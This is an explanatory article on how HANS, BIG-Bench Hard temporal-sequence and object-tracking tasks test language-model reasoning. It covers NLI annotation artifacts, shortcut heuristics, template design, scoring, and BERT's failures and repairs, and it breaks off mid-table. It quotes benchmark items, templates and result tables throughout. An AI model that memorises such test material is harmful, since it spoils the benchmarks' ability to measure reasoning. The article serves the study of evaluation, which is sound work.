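# HANS, temporal-sequence puzzles and object-tracking tasks: how they test language-model reasoning

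## Inference, shortcuts and changing states: the background

HANS, temporal-sequence puzzles and object-tracking tasks test how language models reason about short English texts. A language model is a neural network that learns the patterns of a language from large amounts of text, mostly by predicting words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to judge whether the first sentence makes the second one true. In a temporal-sequence puzzle, the model is given a list of what a person did during a day and has to work out when that person was free to do something else. In an object-tracking task, several people each start with an object and make a series of exchanges, and the model has to work out who holds what at the end. Both kinds of task come from BIG-bench,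 a large collection of language-model tests, and are included in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a 2022 selection of its harder tasks.

Every item in these tests has one correct answer, so a script can mark the responses. The people who run the tests usually want to know whether the model worked out its answer from the text or used a rule that just tends to be right, and the mark alone cannot show this.

### Natural-language inference

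Natural-language inference (NLI), called recognizing textual entailment in older work, is the task of deciding whether one sentence or passage (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. Most NLI datasets use three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

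These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 workers saw captions of photographs, without the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Using captions tied both sentences in a pair to the same scene. Without that, it would be unclear whether "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", because the sentences could be about different boats. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. Including the original writer's label, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

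Photo captions are short and literal, and they rarely involve time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman therefore repeated the method in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) with premises from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Their corpus, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Five of the ten genres appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can test models on unfamiliar genres.

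Entailment in these corpora is looser than in logic. Workers were told to rely on the premise and their knowledge of the world, and the labels reflect what ordinary readers would accept. HANS uses two labels, while SNLI and MNLI use three. In HANS, a pair is labeled entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, and non-entailment if the hypothesis is neutral or contradictory.

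### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or heuristic, is a rule that gives right answers on common examples without the reasoning the test is meant to require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells a story about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

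The same paper illustrates the mechanism with a small artificial case. A network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it had learned the positions, not the shapes. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because it comes from the same source as the training data, where the rule about corners and the rule about shapes give identical answers.

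NLI turned out to have a similar shortcut. Whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise depends on the premise, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses should do no better than one that always picks the most common label. That label is correct for about 34% of SNLI and 35% of MNLI, close to the chance level of one in three. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67% of SNLI and between 52% and 54% of MNLI correctly.

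Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural model. The model reached 69% on SNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. On one of those six, a set about the roles of participants in an event, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences scored 80.6%. On the other four it gave every pair the same label, so not all NLI datasets have this leak.

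The information leaks through the workers' habits. For a word w and a label l, Poliak and colleagues computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of the hypotheses containing w that carry the label l. With three equally common labels, a word that tells nothing has a value near one third for each of them. A value near 1 means that the word alone nearly gives the label away. Gururangan and colleagues, using a related measure, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, and neutral hypotheses tended to add a reason or a purpose. The worked example in the SNLI instructions has animals, outdoors and a purpose clause (the puppies run "to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers.

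This is stronger evidence about the data than about any particular model. A model that reads both sentences can use a clue in the hypothesis, but it may not. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. They then ran full NLI models on each part. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Heavy reliance on giveaway words would produce a gap like that, but so would a hard part whose pairs are simply more difficult, at least to some extent. The split is not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

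*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes the same kind of clues in NLI pairs written by language models instead of crowd workers. The check for these clues is still in use. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" again top the list of signs of contradiction.

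A hypothesis-only classifier can detect only shortcuts that ignore the premise. It is much easier to mistake a shortcut for inference when it compares the two sentences, as does a rule that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues give the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", for which the rule is right. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still answers "entailment" because the words are the same, but it is now wrong. HANS tests for this rule and two narrower versions of it.

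### States, changes and depth

Object-tracking tasks describe a situation that changes, whereas each sentence pair above describes a single situation. A state is the set of facts that hold at one point in a story, such as who has which ball. State tracking means working out the current state from a starting state and a series of changes. Suppose Alice has a yellow ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a pink one. Claire and Alice swap balls, and then Alice and Bob swap.

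| Point in the story | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yellow | blue | pink |
| After Claire and Alice swap | pink | blue | yellow |
| After Alice and Bob swap | blue | pink | yellow |

Depth is the number of changes between the starting state and the question, which is two here. Bob takes part only in the second swap, but the ball he ends up with depends on both, because Alice got the pink ball in the first swap and passed it to him in the second. A reader who missed the first swap would think Bob had the yellow ball.

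The example is the first part of a BBH item that Kearns (2026) reprints in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In the full item, Claire and Bob then swap, which leaves Bob with the yellow ball. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the same three swaps to illustrate a typical error, a solution that carries out two swaps correctly, omits the third and gives Bob the pink ball. A reader who noticed only the middle swap, between Alice and Bob, would give Bob Alice's original yellow ball and still get the full item right.

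A question about a long story can still be easy, since some of the changes in the story may not affect the answer. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) accounts for this in a task where the model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by between one and twelve operations that alter the contents, and has to state what is in each box. The paper reports accuracy separately by the number of operations that affected the box in question. If none did, the model can answer correctly by copying the opening description, without any tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) also distinguishes tracking changes from answering questions about a fixed situation. Linking an object to its holder in a fixed situation, which researchers call binding, is a prerequisite for tracking, but testing whether a model can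 do more than binding requires changes.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

Researchers give these tests to models in two ways. In the first, fine-tuning, they take a model that has already learned from general text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, using labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. The result is a classifier that can do only that task, such as choosing among the three NLI labels. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, the strongest model in the original HANS experiments, on MNLI and then tested it on HANS.

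Prompting does not change a model's weights. A general model receives the task as text and continues it with an answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes prompts by the number of solved examples they include: none (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or several (few-shot, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3).

The choice between fine-tuning and prompting affects what researchers can find out about shortcuts. A fine-tuned classifier's labelled training set is known, so researchers can count how many of its examples reward a given shortcut. A prompted model has less opportunity to pick up the quirks of one narrow dataset, which Brown and colleagues list as an advantage of prompting. But it has been trained on a huge amount of web text, which may include the test. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text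 for such contamination and marked or withheld some results because of it.

A prompted model can also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) obtained such steps by putting them into the prompt's solved examples. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first includes the steps: two cans hold six balls, and five plus six is 11. In the paper's experiments, the method helped only very large models, of around 100 billion parameters.

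Another of their examples is a small state-tracking problem. A coin lies heads up, Maybelle flips it, Shalonda does not, and the question is whether it is still heads up. In the worked solution, the coin was flipped once, which is an odd number of times, so it now shows tails. Counting flips solves every problem of this form without following the coin from one person to the next. Wei and colleagues caution that the written steps suggest how a model may have reached its answer but don't establish what computation produced it.

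### Where the tests came from

HANS was designed to test for particular suspected shortcuts, using sentence pairs on which those shortcuts fail. The temporal-sequences and shuffled-objects tasks come instead from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of 204 tasks. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models soon beat the average human rater on 65% of them. In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues looked for the tasks on which models had not yet done so. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, with fewer than 103 examples, without human scores for comparison, or without multiple-choice or exact-match marking. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. The remaining 23 tasks became BBH.

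So a task got into BBH because models did badly on it at the time and it was easy to mark. None of the filters excluded tasks that a shortcut could solve. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), written after leading models had passed 90% on BBH, describes one such shortcut in a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, where the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands. The calendar and ball-swapping tasks may not have similar shortcuts, but their difficulty for the models of 2022 is no evidence of that.

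Construct validity, a term from psychology that Kearns applies to language models, is the degree to which a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. A right answer is evidence of a procedure only to the extent that other procedures would have given a different answer. The reader who noticed only the middle swap shows how easily different procedures can give the same answer. The coin problem raises another difficulty, because counting flips is not quite following the coin, yet it would be strange to penalize it. For sentence pairs, calendars and swapped balls, the question is what must be true of a test before a right answer shows the right procedure.

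## How HANS is built and scored

HANS tests whether models rely on the word-matching rule or two narrower versions of it. McCoy and colleagues call these three rules the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics, and wrote separate sentence pairs for each.

### Three heuristics, each a special case of the last

Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails every hypothesis made from its words, in any order. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails only hypotheses that appear in it as an unbroken run of words. The constituent heuristic also requires that run to be a constituent, a complete grammatical unit such as a whole clause.

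| Heuristic | A pair where it is right | A pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

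Every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. So whenever the constituent heuristic predicts entailment, the subsequence heuristic does too, and whenever the subsequence heuristic does, so does lexical overlap. The reverse is not true. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it is not a constituent, because "the lawyer" goes with "near" and it was the senator who danced. The two broader heuristics wrongly predict entailment for this pair, while the constituent heuristic does not apply.

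The three heuristics also match three kinds of language model that were common before 2019. Some models ignored word order, some read a sentence from left to right, and some worked from a diagram of its grammar. McCoy and colleagues expected each kind to be prone to a different heuristic.

### From a template to a sentence pair

Each heuristic has five kinds of pair that support it, where "entailment" is the right answer, and five that contradict it, for a total of 30 subcases. A program generated 1,000 pairs for each subcase, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, 15,000 with each label.

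The simplest subcase swaps the subject and the object. In *templates.py*, the file of templates behind the dataset, its entry has six numbered slots:

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed content | the | any noun | any transitive verb | the | any noun | full stop |
| One random draw | the | professor | recognized | the | secretaries | . |

Reading the slots in order gives the premise, "The professor recognized the secretaries." A second list in the entry, 3, 4, 2, 0, 1, 5, gives the order of the slots in the hypothesis, "The secretaries recognized the professor." This is the first pair in *hans testset*, a public copy of pairs in the HANS format. The template includes the label, so nobody has to judge the individual pair.

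The template uses 16 occupation nouns, each in the singular and the plural, and 16 transitive verbs. With two different noun forms, it can produce 32 × 31 × 16 = 15,872 pairs, of which HANS includes 1,000. Other subcases need more than one template. Non-entailed pairs with a relative clause need twelve, because the clause can modify the subject or the object and the hypothesis can recombine the nouns in several ways.

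*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which reports HANS results for a very large model, describes each subcase as a test of a specific grammatical structure. The lexical overlap subcases use swaps, prepositional phrases, relative clauses, "and" and the passive. Several of these structures occur with both labels. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators" but not "The senators helped the managers". HANS has 1,000 passive pairs of each type, so the presence of the passive alone doesn't help a model predict the label.

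Some of the subsequence subcases come from research on sentences that mislead human readers. "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" contains the words "the actors presented the doctors", but it means that the doctors arrived, and it leaves out what the actors presented. The constituent subcases depend on what particular words mean. "Knew that" guarantees that the clause after it is true, but "said that" does not. The same difference separates "because" from "unless", "and" from "or", and "certainly" from "probably". A model could get nearly all of these pairs right by knowing which words guarantee that their clause is true. Knowing this is a large part of understanding the words, so it would be odd to call it a shortcut.

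### What the controls rule out

McCoy and colleagues added three controls to HANS because a wrong answer is informative only if the heuristic is its likely cause, and a right answer only if there was no easier way to get it.

The nouns in HANS's core vocabulary can all sensibly be the subject of every verb and the object of every transitive verb. For example, professors and secretaries can recognize each other. This is meant to keep a model from rejecting a hypothesis because it is implausible. If a premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books cannot read. Where a template needed words outside the core vocabulary, the researchers chose them by hand.

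HANS also controls for what a model could have learned from MNLI, the training set for the first models tested. Recognizing that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" requires knowing that a clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to expect this of a model whose training data only had "believed" before a noun. For pairs that depend on such knowledge, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction.

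The last control separates the heuristics. Because they are nested, a pair meant to test lexical overlap could also fit the subsequence heuristic, and either could cause an error on it. To prevent this, no hypothesis in the lexical overlap pairs is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence pairs is a constituent of the premise. A model that uses only the constituent heuristic should therefore fail on different parts of HANS than a model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic.

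### Two labels from three

McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into non-entailment because the two are hard to tell apart in many of these pairs. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the pair is neutral because the actor may also have helped the judge. But someone who says the premise usually implies that the help went only one way, so MNLI's crowd workers might well have labeled the pair a contradiction.

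McCoy and colleagues scored a model by taking the most probable of its three labels and counting both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses the same conversion. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) instead adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction before comparing the sum with the probability of entailment.

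The two methods can give different results. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. The first method records "entailment" because it is the most probable label. The second records "non-entailment" because neutral and contradiction add up to 0.60. This can happen only if no label has more than half of the probability. In the original experiments one label almost always did, so the choice of method made little difference. It could matter more for a model that spreads its probability more evenly. McCoy and colleagues also tried merging neutral and contradiction before training, and the models still answered "entailment" almost every time.

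### Why one percentage is not enough

Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore answer "entailment" 30,000 times. It gets all 15,000 entailed pairs right and all 15,000 non-entailed pairs wrong:

(15,000 + 0) / 30,000 = 50%.

Random guessing also scores 50%, but it has no systematic preference. To tell the two apart, researchers split the results by heuristic and correct label, which gives six cells of 5,000 pairs each. The table shows the scores that several simple procedures would get, calculated from the design of the dataset and the templates. In the rows for the subsequence and constituent heuristics, the model answers "non-entailment" whenever its heuristic does not apply.

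| Procedure | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap heuristic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Subsequence heuristic | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Constituent heuristic | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
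| Coin toss between two labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random choice of three labels | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| "Entailment" if word order is kept | 70% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 58% |

Five different procedures get the same overall score. Choosing randomly among three labels scores higher on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones because two of the three labels count as non-entailment. So if a three-label model scores 67% on the non-entailed half of HANS but only 33% on the entailed half, the 67% is not evidence of skill.

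The procedure in the bottom row answers "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise in the same order, even with other words between them. This shortcut labels most of the lexical overlap pairs correctly. Among the non-entailed pairs, it fails only on passives, one subcase of five. Among the entailed pairs, it fails on passives and on about half of one relative-clause subcase. The two zeros in the subsequence and constituent cells show that the procedure does not understand who did what to whom, though a researcher who looked only at the lexical overlap results might think it did.

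The BERT model in the original experiments, for example, scored 84% on MNLI and averaged about 55% across the six HANS cells, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it scored only 16% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, so it must have strongly preferred the wrong answer on those pairs.

Each cell averages five subcases. The scoring script that accompanies HANS also prints accuracy for each subcase and each template, which is useful because the subcases can differ widely. BERT's 16%, for example, includes 39% on sentences with "and" and 0% on simple swaps.

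### How people do on HANS

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS, because a model's failure would be hard to interpret if people could not answer the questions either. They divided HANS into 114 finer categories, with a separate one for each key word, such as "believed" or "thought". They took 20 pairs from each category and asked for five judgements per pair on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 57 of these pairs and ten control pairs. In five controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis negated the premise.

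The researchers excluded 105 of the 200 workers for getting a control wrong. The excluded workers had spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each example, against 8.9 seconds for the others, so many of them were probably not reading carefully. But the human score is based only on the remaining 95, so it reflects how attentive workers perform rather than typical ones.

The 95 workers were right 76% of the time. Three linguists who did not know the project (two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher) each judged one pair from every category and averaged 97%. Workers from the same marketplace had reached 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Some of that difficulty was already known from psychology. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry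 had played the violin.

A preference for overlapping words does not explain the workers' mistakes. They were right on 75% of entailed pairs and 77% of non-entailed ones. Anyone using the overlap heuristic would have passed all ten controls, because a negated hypothesis contains a word that the premise lacks, so the exclusions cannot have removed such people. But if even a fifth of the remaining workers had answered "entailment" throughout, and the rest had been equally accurate on both labels, accuracy would have been 20 points higher on entailed pairs than on non-entailed ones, instead of two points lower.

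The 76% is still a rough benchmark for models. Each of the 114 categories contributed the same number of pairs to the human sample, so subcases with many key words count for more in that sample than in HANS. The linguists' 97% is better evidence that a careful reader can work out the labels from the sentences.

### Disputable labels

A few labels are still open to argument. The word lists in *templates.py* treat a clause after "before" as true, so "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept". But a clause after "before" can describe something that never happened, as in "The guard caught the prisoner before the prisoner escaped". The lists also treat "clearly" and "obviously" as guarantees that a statement is true, although people often use both words for things they have only inferred. Based on the templates' probabilities, about 140 pairs depend on "before" in this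 way and about 290 depend on the two adverbs.

All of these pairs are in the entailed constituent cell and make up less than a tenth of it. A model that applied the stricter reading would lose a few points there, but the disputed words cannot explain a score near zero on non-entailed pairs.

The non-entailment labels raise a different problem, because HANS applies a stricter standard than MNLI. "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not guarantee that the lawyer saw the banker, but an MNLI worker, asked for a common-sense judgement, might have believed the tourists and chosen "entailment". A model trained on such judgements could give the same answer without relying on the constituent heuristic. This problem applies to examples with reported speech and perhaps to those with "probably", but hardly to those that swap subject and object.

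### Unfamiliar constructions and artificial sentences

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a more general objection in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They point out that overlap is a legitimate clue. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor", which overlaps with it less. A good model should respond to that difference, but it should not treat overlap as sufficient for entailment. To test whether a model makes this mistake, a researcher has to keep the overlap high while changing the label. Something else in the sentences must then change too, and the model may fail because of that.

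HANS pairs often also contain a construction that is rare in MNLI, such as a passive or an adverb like "probably". Joshi and colleagues compared non-entailed HANS pairs with non-entailed MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. The overlap problem therefore looks much smaller when measured on MNLI alone.

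The comparison probably makes it look too small. Up to a fifth of the words in those MNLI hypotheses can be missing from the premise, and an added "not" may reveal the label. The objection also doesn't cover every subcase. "The doctor saw the lawyer" is an ordinary sentence, yet the original BERT model got 0% on subject-object swaps like this one. Unfamiliar constructions may well explain part of a low HANS score, so it makes sense to look at the swaps separately.

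The 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* notes that templates give a researcher control over the vocabulary but make the sentences less natural. In HANS, professors, bankers and tourists advise, avoid and thank one another in the past tense. A mistake in a template is also repeated across the examples generated from it. One of the twelve relative-clause templates in the published code lists an article twice, so it produces hypotheses containing "the the".

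Every HANS hypothesis reuses the words of its premise, so the dataset doesn't test whether a model understands synonyms or uses world knowledge. It also doesn't test whether a model treats words like "nobody" or "never" in a hypothesis as signs of contradiction, because no hypothesis contains them. HANS covers only English. *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) introduced a Chinese counterpart with 1,941 pairs, made from 29 templates for lexical overlap and 11 for subsequences, but none for constituents.

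Some HANS pairs can also be labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis that starts with a bare plural, such as "Professors mentioned the lawyer", is always entailed, and so is one that leaves out an expected object, such as "The author read." A hypothesis that ends in a phrase like "paid in the office" is never entailed. These patterns cover three subcases, or 3,000 pairs. They are harmless if a model has been trained only on MNLI, because that training wouldn't teach it to link them with those labels. A model trained on other pairs from the same templates could learn the patterns and answer without using the premise.

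## Why trained classifiers failed HANS and what repaired them

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without using their order. ESIM is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. SPINN combines words into phrases based on the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT, unlike the other three, had already been trained on a large amount of general text before its training on MNLI.

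| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Every model scored at least 93% on examples where the heuristics give the right answer, but nine of the twelve scores were below 10% on examples where they give the wrong one.

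BERT's 16% on non-entailed overlap pairs comes from three of the five subcases. It scored 39% on sentences with "and", 25% on sentences with a prepositional phrase and 18% on sentences with a relative clause, but 0% on passives and swaps. It was also uneven on conditionals. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" guarantees neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. On such sentences, BERT rejected the first conclusion about half the time and never rejected the second.

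### Training data or architecture

MNLI gives a model little reason to avoid the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs to which each one applies:

| Heuristic | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The first row includes the pairs in the second row, and the second includes those in the third. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to call such pairs contradictions and still use the heuristic everywhere else. The other 128 pairs are about 0.03% of the training set, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses almost no accuracy on MNLI.

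Pairs with partial overlap favor the heuristic too. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, measured the share of distinct words in a pair that occur in both sentences. It averaged 33% for entailed pairs and 22% for the rest. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses may have found it easiest to write a true sentence by reusing words from the premise.

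The evidence that architecture matters is weaker. McCoy and colleagues note that SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data. They conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that a model built around grammar can use it. But SPINN also did worse on entailed pairs. A model that answers "entailment" less often, regardless of what the sentences mean, loses on entailed pairs what it gains on non-entailed ones, so its average over the two labels stays at 50%.

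SPINN averages 51% on subsequence pairs, the same as DA and ESIM, and 52% on constituent pairs, where the other two average 50%. So most of SPINN's apparent advantage comes from answering "entailment" a little less often. BERT averages about 56% on overlap pairs and 57% on constituent pairs, which shows that it tells the two labels apart somewhat better, but this could come from its earlier training rather than its architecture.

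BERT probably knew enough grammar to handle the subject-object swaps. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier tests in which the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. On this view, fine-tuning on MNLI didn't teach the model that the difference matters for inference.

### The same training, repeated 100 times

Chance also affects how well a trained classifier does on HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, the runs scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

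| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "And" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The 0% on swaps in the original experiment was therefore an unlucky result, though no run did well. The runs consistently failed on passives and on pairs testing the narrower heuristics, with none scoring above 14% on non-entailed subsequence pairs or above 24% on non-entailed constituent pairs.

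McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MNLI equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs that did well on overlap pairs and runs that did badly occupy separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training error. To tell whether a new training method helps, researchers therefore have to compare several runs of each method.

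### Adding counterexamples

If MNLI contains too few counterexamples, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS subcases, none of them identical to a pair in HANS, and retrained each model on MNLI plus these pairs. BERT then scored 100% in all six cells, and ESIM scored at least 99%. BERT's MNLI accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

These scores show that the models can learn the templates, but not that they can infer. DA, which has no information about word order, reached 100% on non-entailed constituent pairs because words like "unless" and "probably" reveal the label. It reached only 26% on non-entailed overlap pairs, where the answer often depends on word order.

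To find out how far the learning transferred, McCoy and colleagues left six subcases out of the added pairs and tested the model on those six. They did this five times, so that each of the 30 subcases was left out once. BERT sometimes did well on both labels. When the added pairs had no sentences that began with an adverb, it still scored 96% on sentences that began with "certainly" or a similar word and 84% on those that began with "probably" or a similar word. After training on MNLI alone, it had scored only 8% on the "probably" group.

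Some runs also produced new errors. Before training on the added pairs, BERT was right on all entailed passives, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". When the added pairs included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, its score on the entailed ones fell to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. In another run, BERT scored 100% on withheld pairs where a word like "unless" introduces the clause, but 3% on pairs where a word like "because" does. It was labeling nearly all of both kinds as non-entailment, so the 100% is not evidence of good transfer.

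BERT's average score on withheld material rose from 12% with MNLI alone to 56% across the 15 non-entailed subcases. Its average across the 15 entailed subcases fell from 98% to 73%, so the combined average rose only from 55% to 64%.

A test on comparatives gives better evidence of transfer. McCoy and colleagues used an existing dataset in which, for example, "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" does not entail "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. After training with the 30,000 added pairs, BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%. On long pairs, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

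In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish between two explanations for BERT's failures. Either BERT lacks the grammatical knowledge, or it has the knowledge but didn't learn from MNLI to use it for inference. BERT should need many examples of each construction if the first explanation is right, while a few examples of one construction should improve results on others if the second is.

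Researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each amount.

| HANS pairs | MNLI only | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
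| Swap, non-entailed | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause, non-entailed | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passive, non-entailed | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Passive, entailed | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| All subsequence, non-entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent, non-entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

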